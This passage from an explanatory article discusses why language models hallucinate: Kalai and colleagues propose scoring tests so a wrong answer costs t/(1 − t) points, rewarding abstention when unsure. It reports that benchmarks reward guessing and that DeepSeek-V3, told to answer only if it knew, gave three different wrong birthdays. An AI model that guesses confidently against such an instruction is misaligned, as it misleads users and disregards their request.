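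The company's best reply is that the cautious model also withholds 90 right answers. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on the use. Someone looking for a film title would probably prefer a guess, but someone asking about a drug dose would not. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the required confidence in each test question. To require confidence above t, the test deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which for 90 per cent is the 9 points in the table. They would add this to the main tests that developers already compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence. They may be right about the incentives, but developers can change how they train their own models without waiting for the tests to change.

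A self-driving car can't abstain as easily as a chatbot, because if it slows down or stops when it is unsure what is ahead, the car behind may hit it. But a chatbot may still guess even when the user asks it to be cautious. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.
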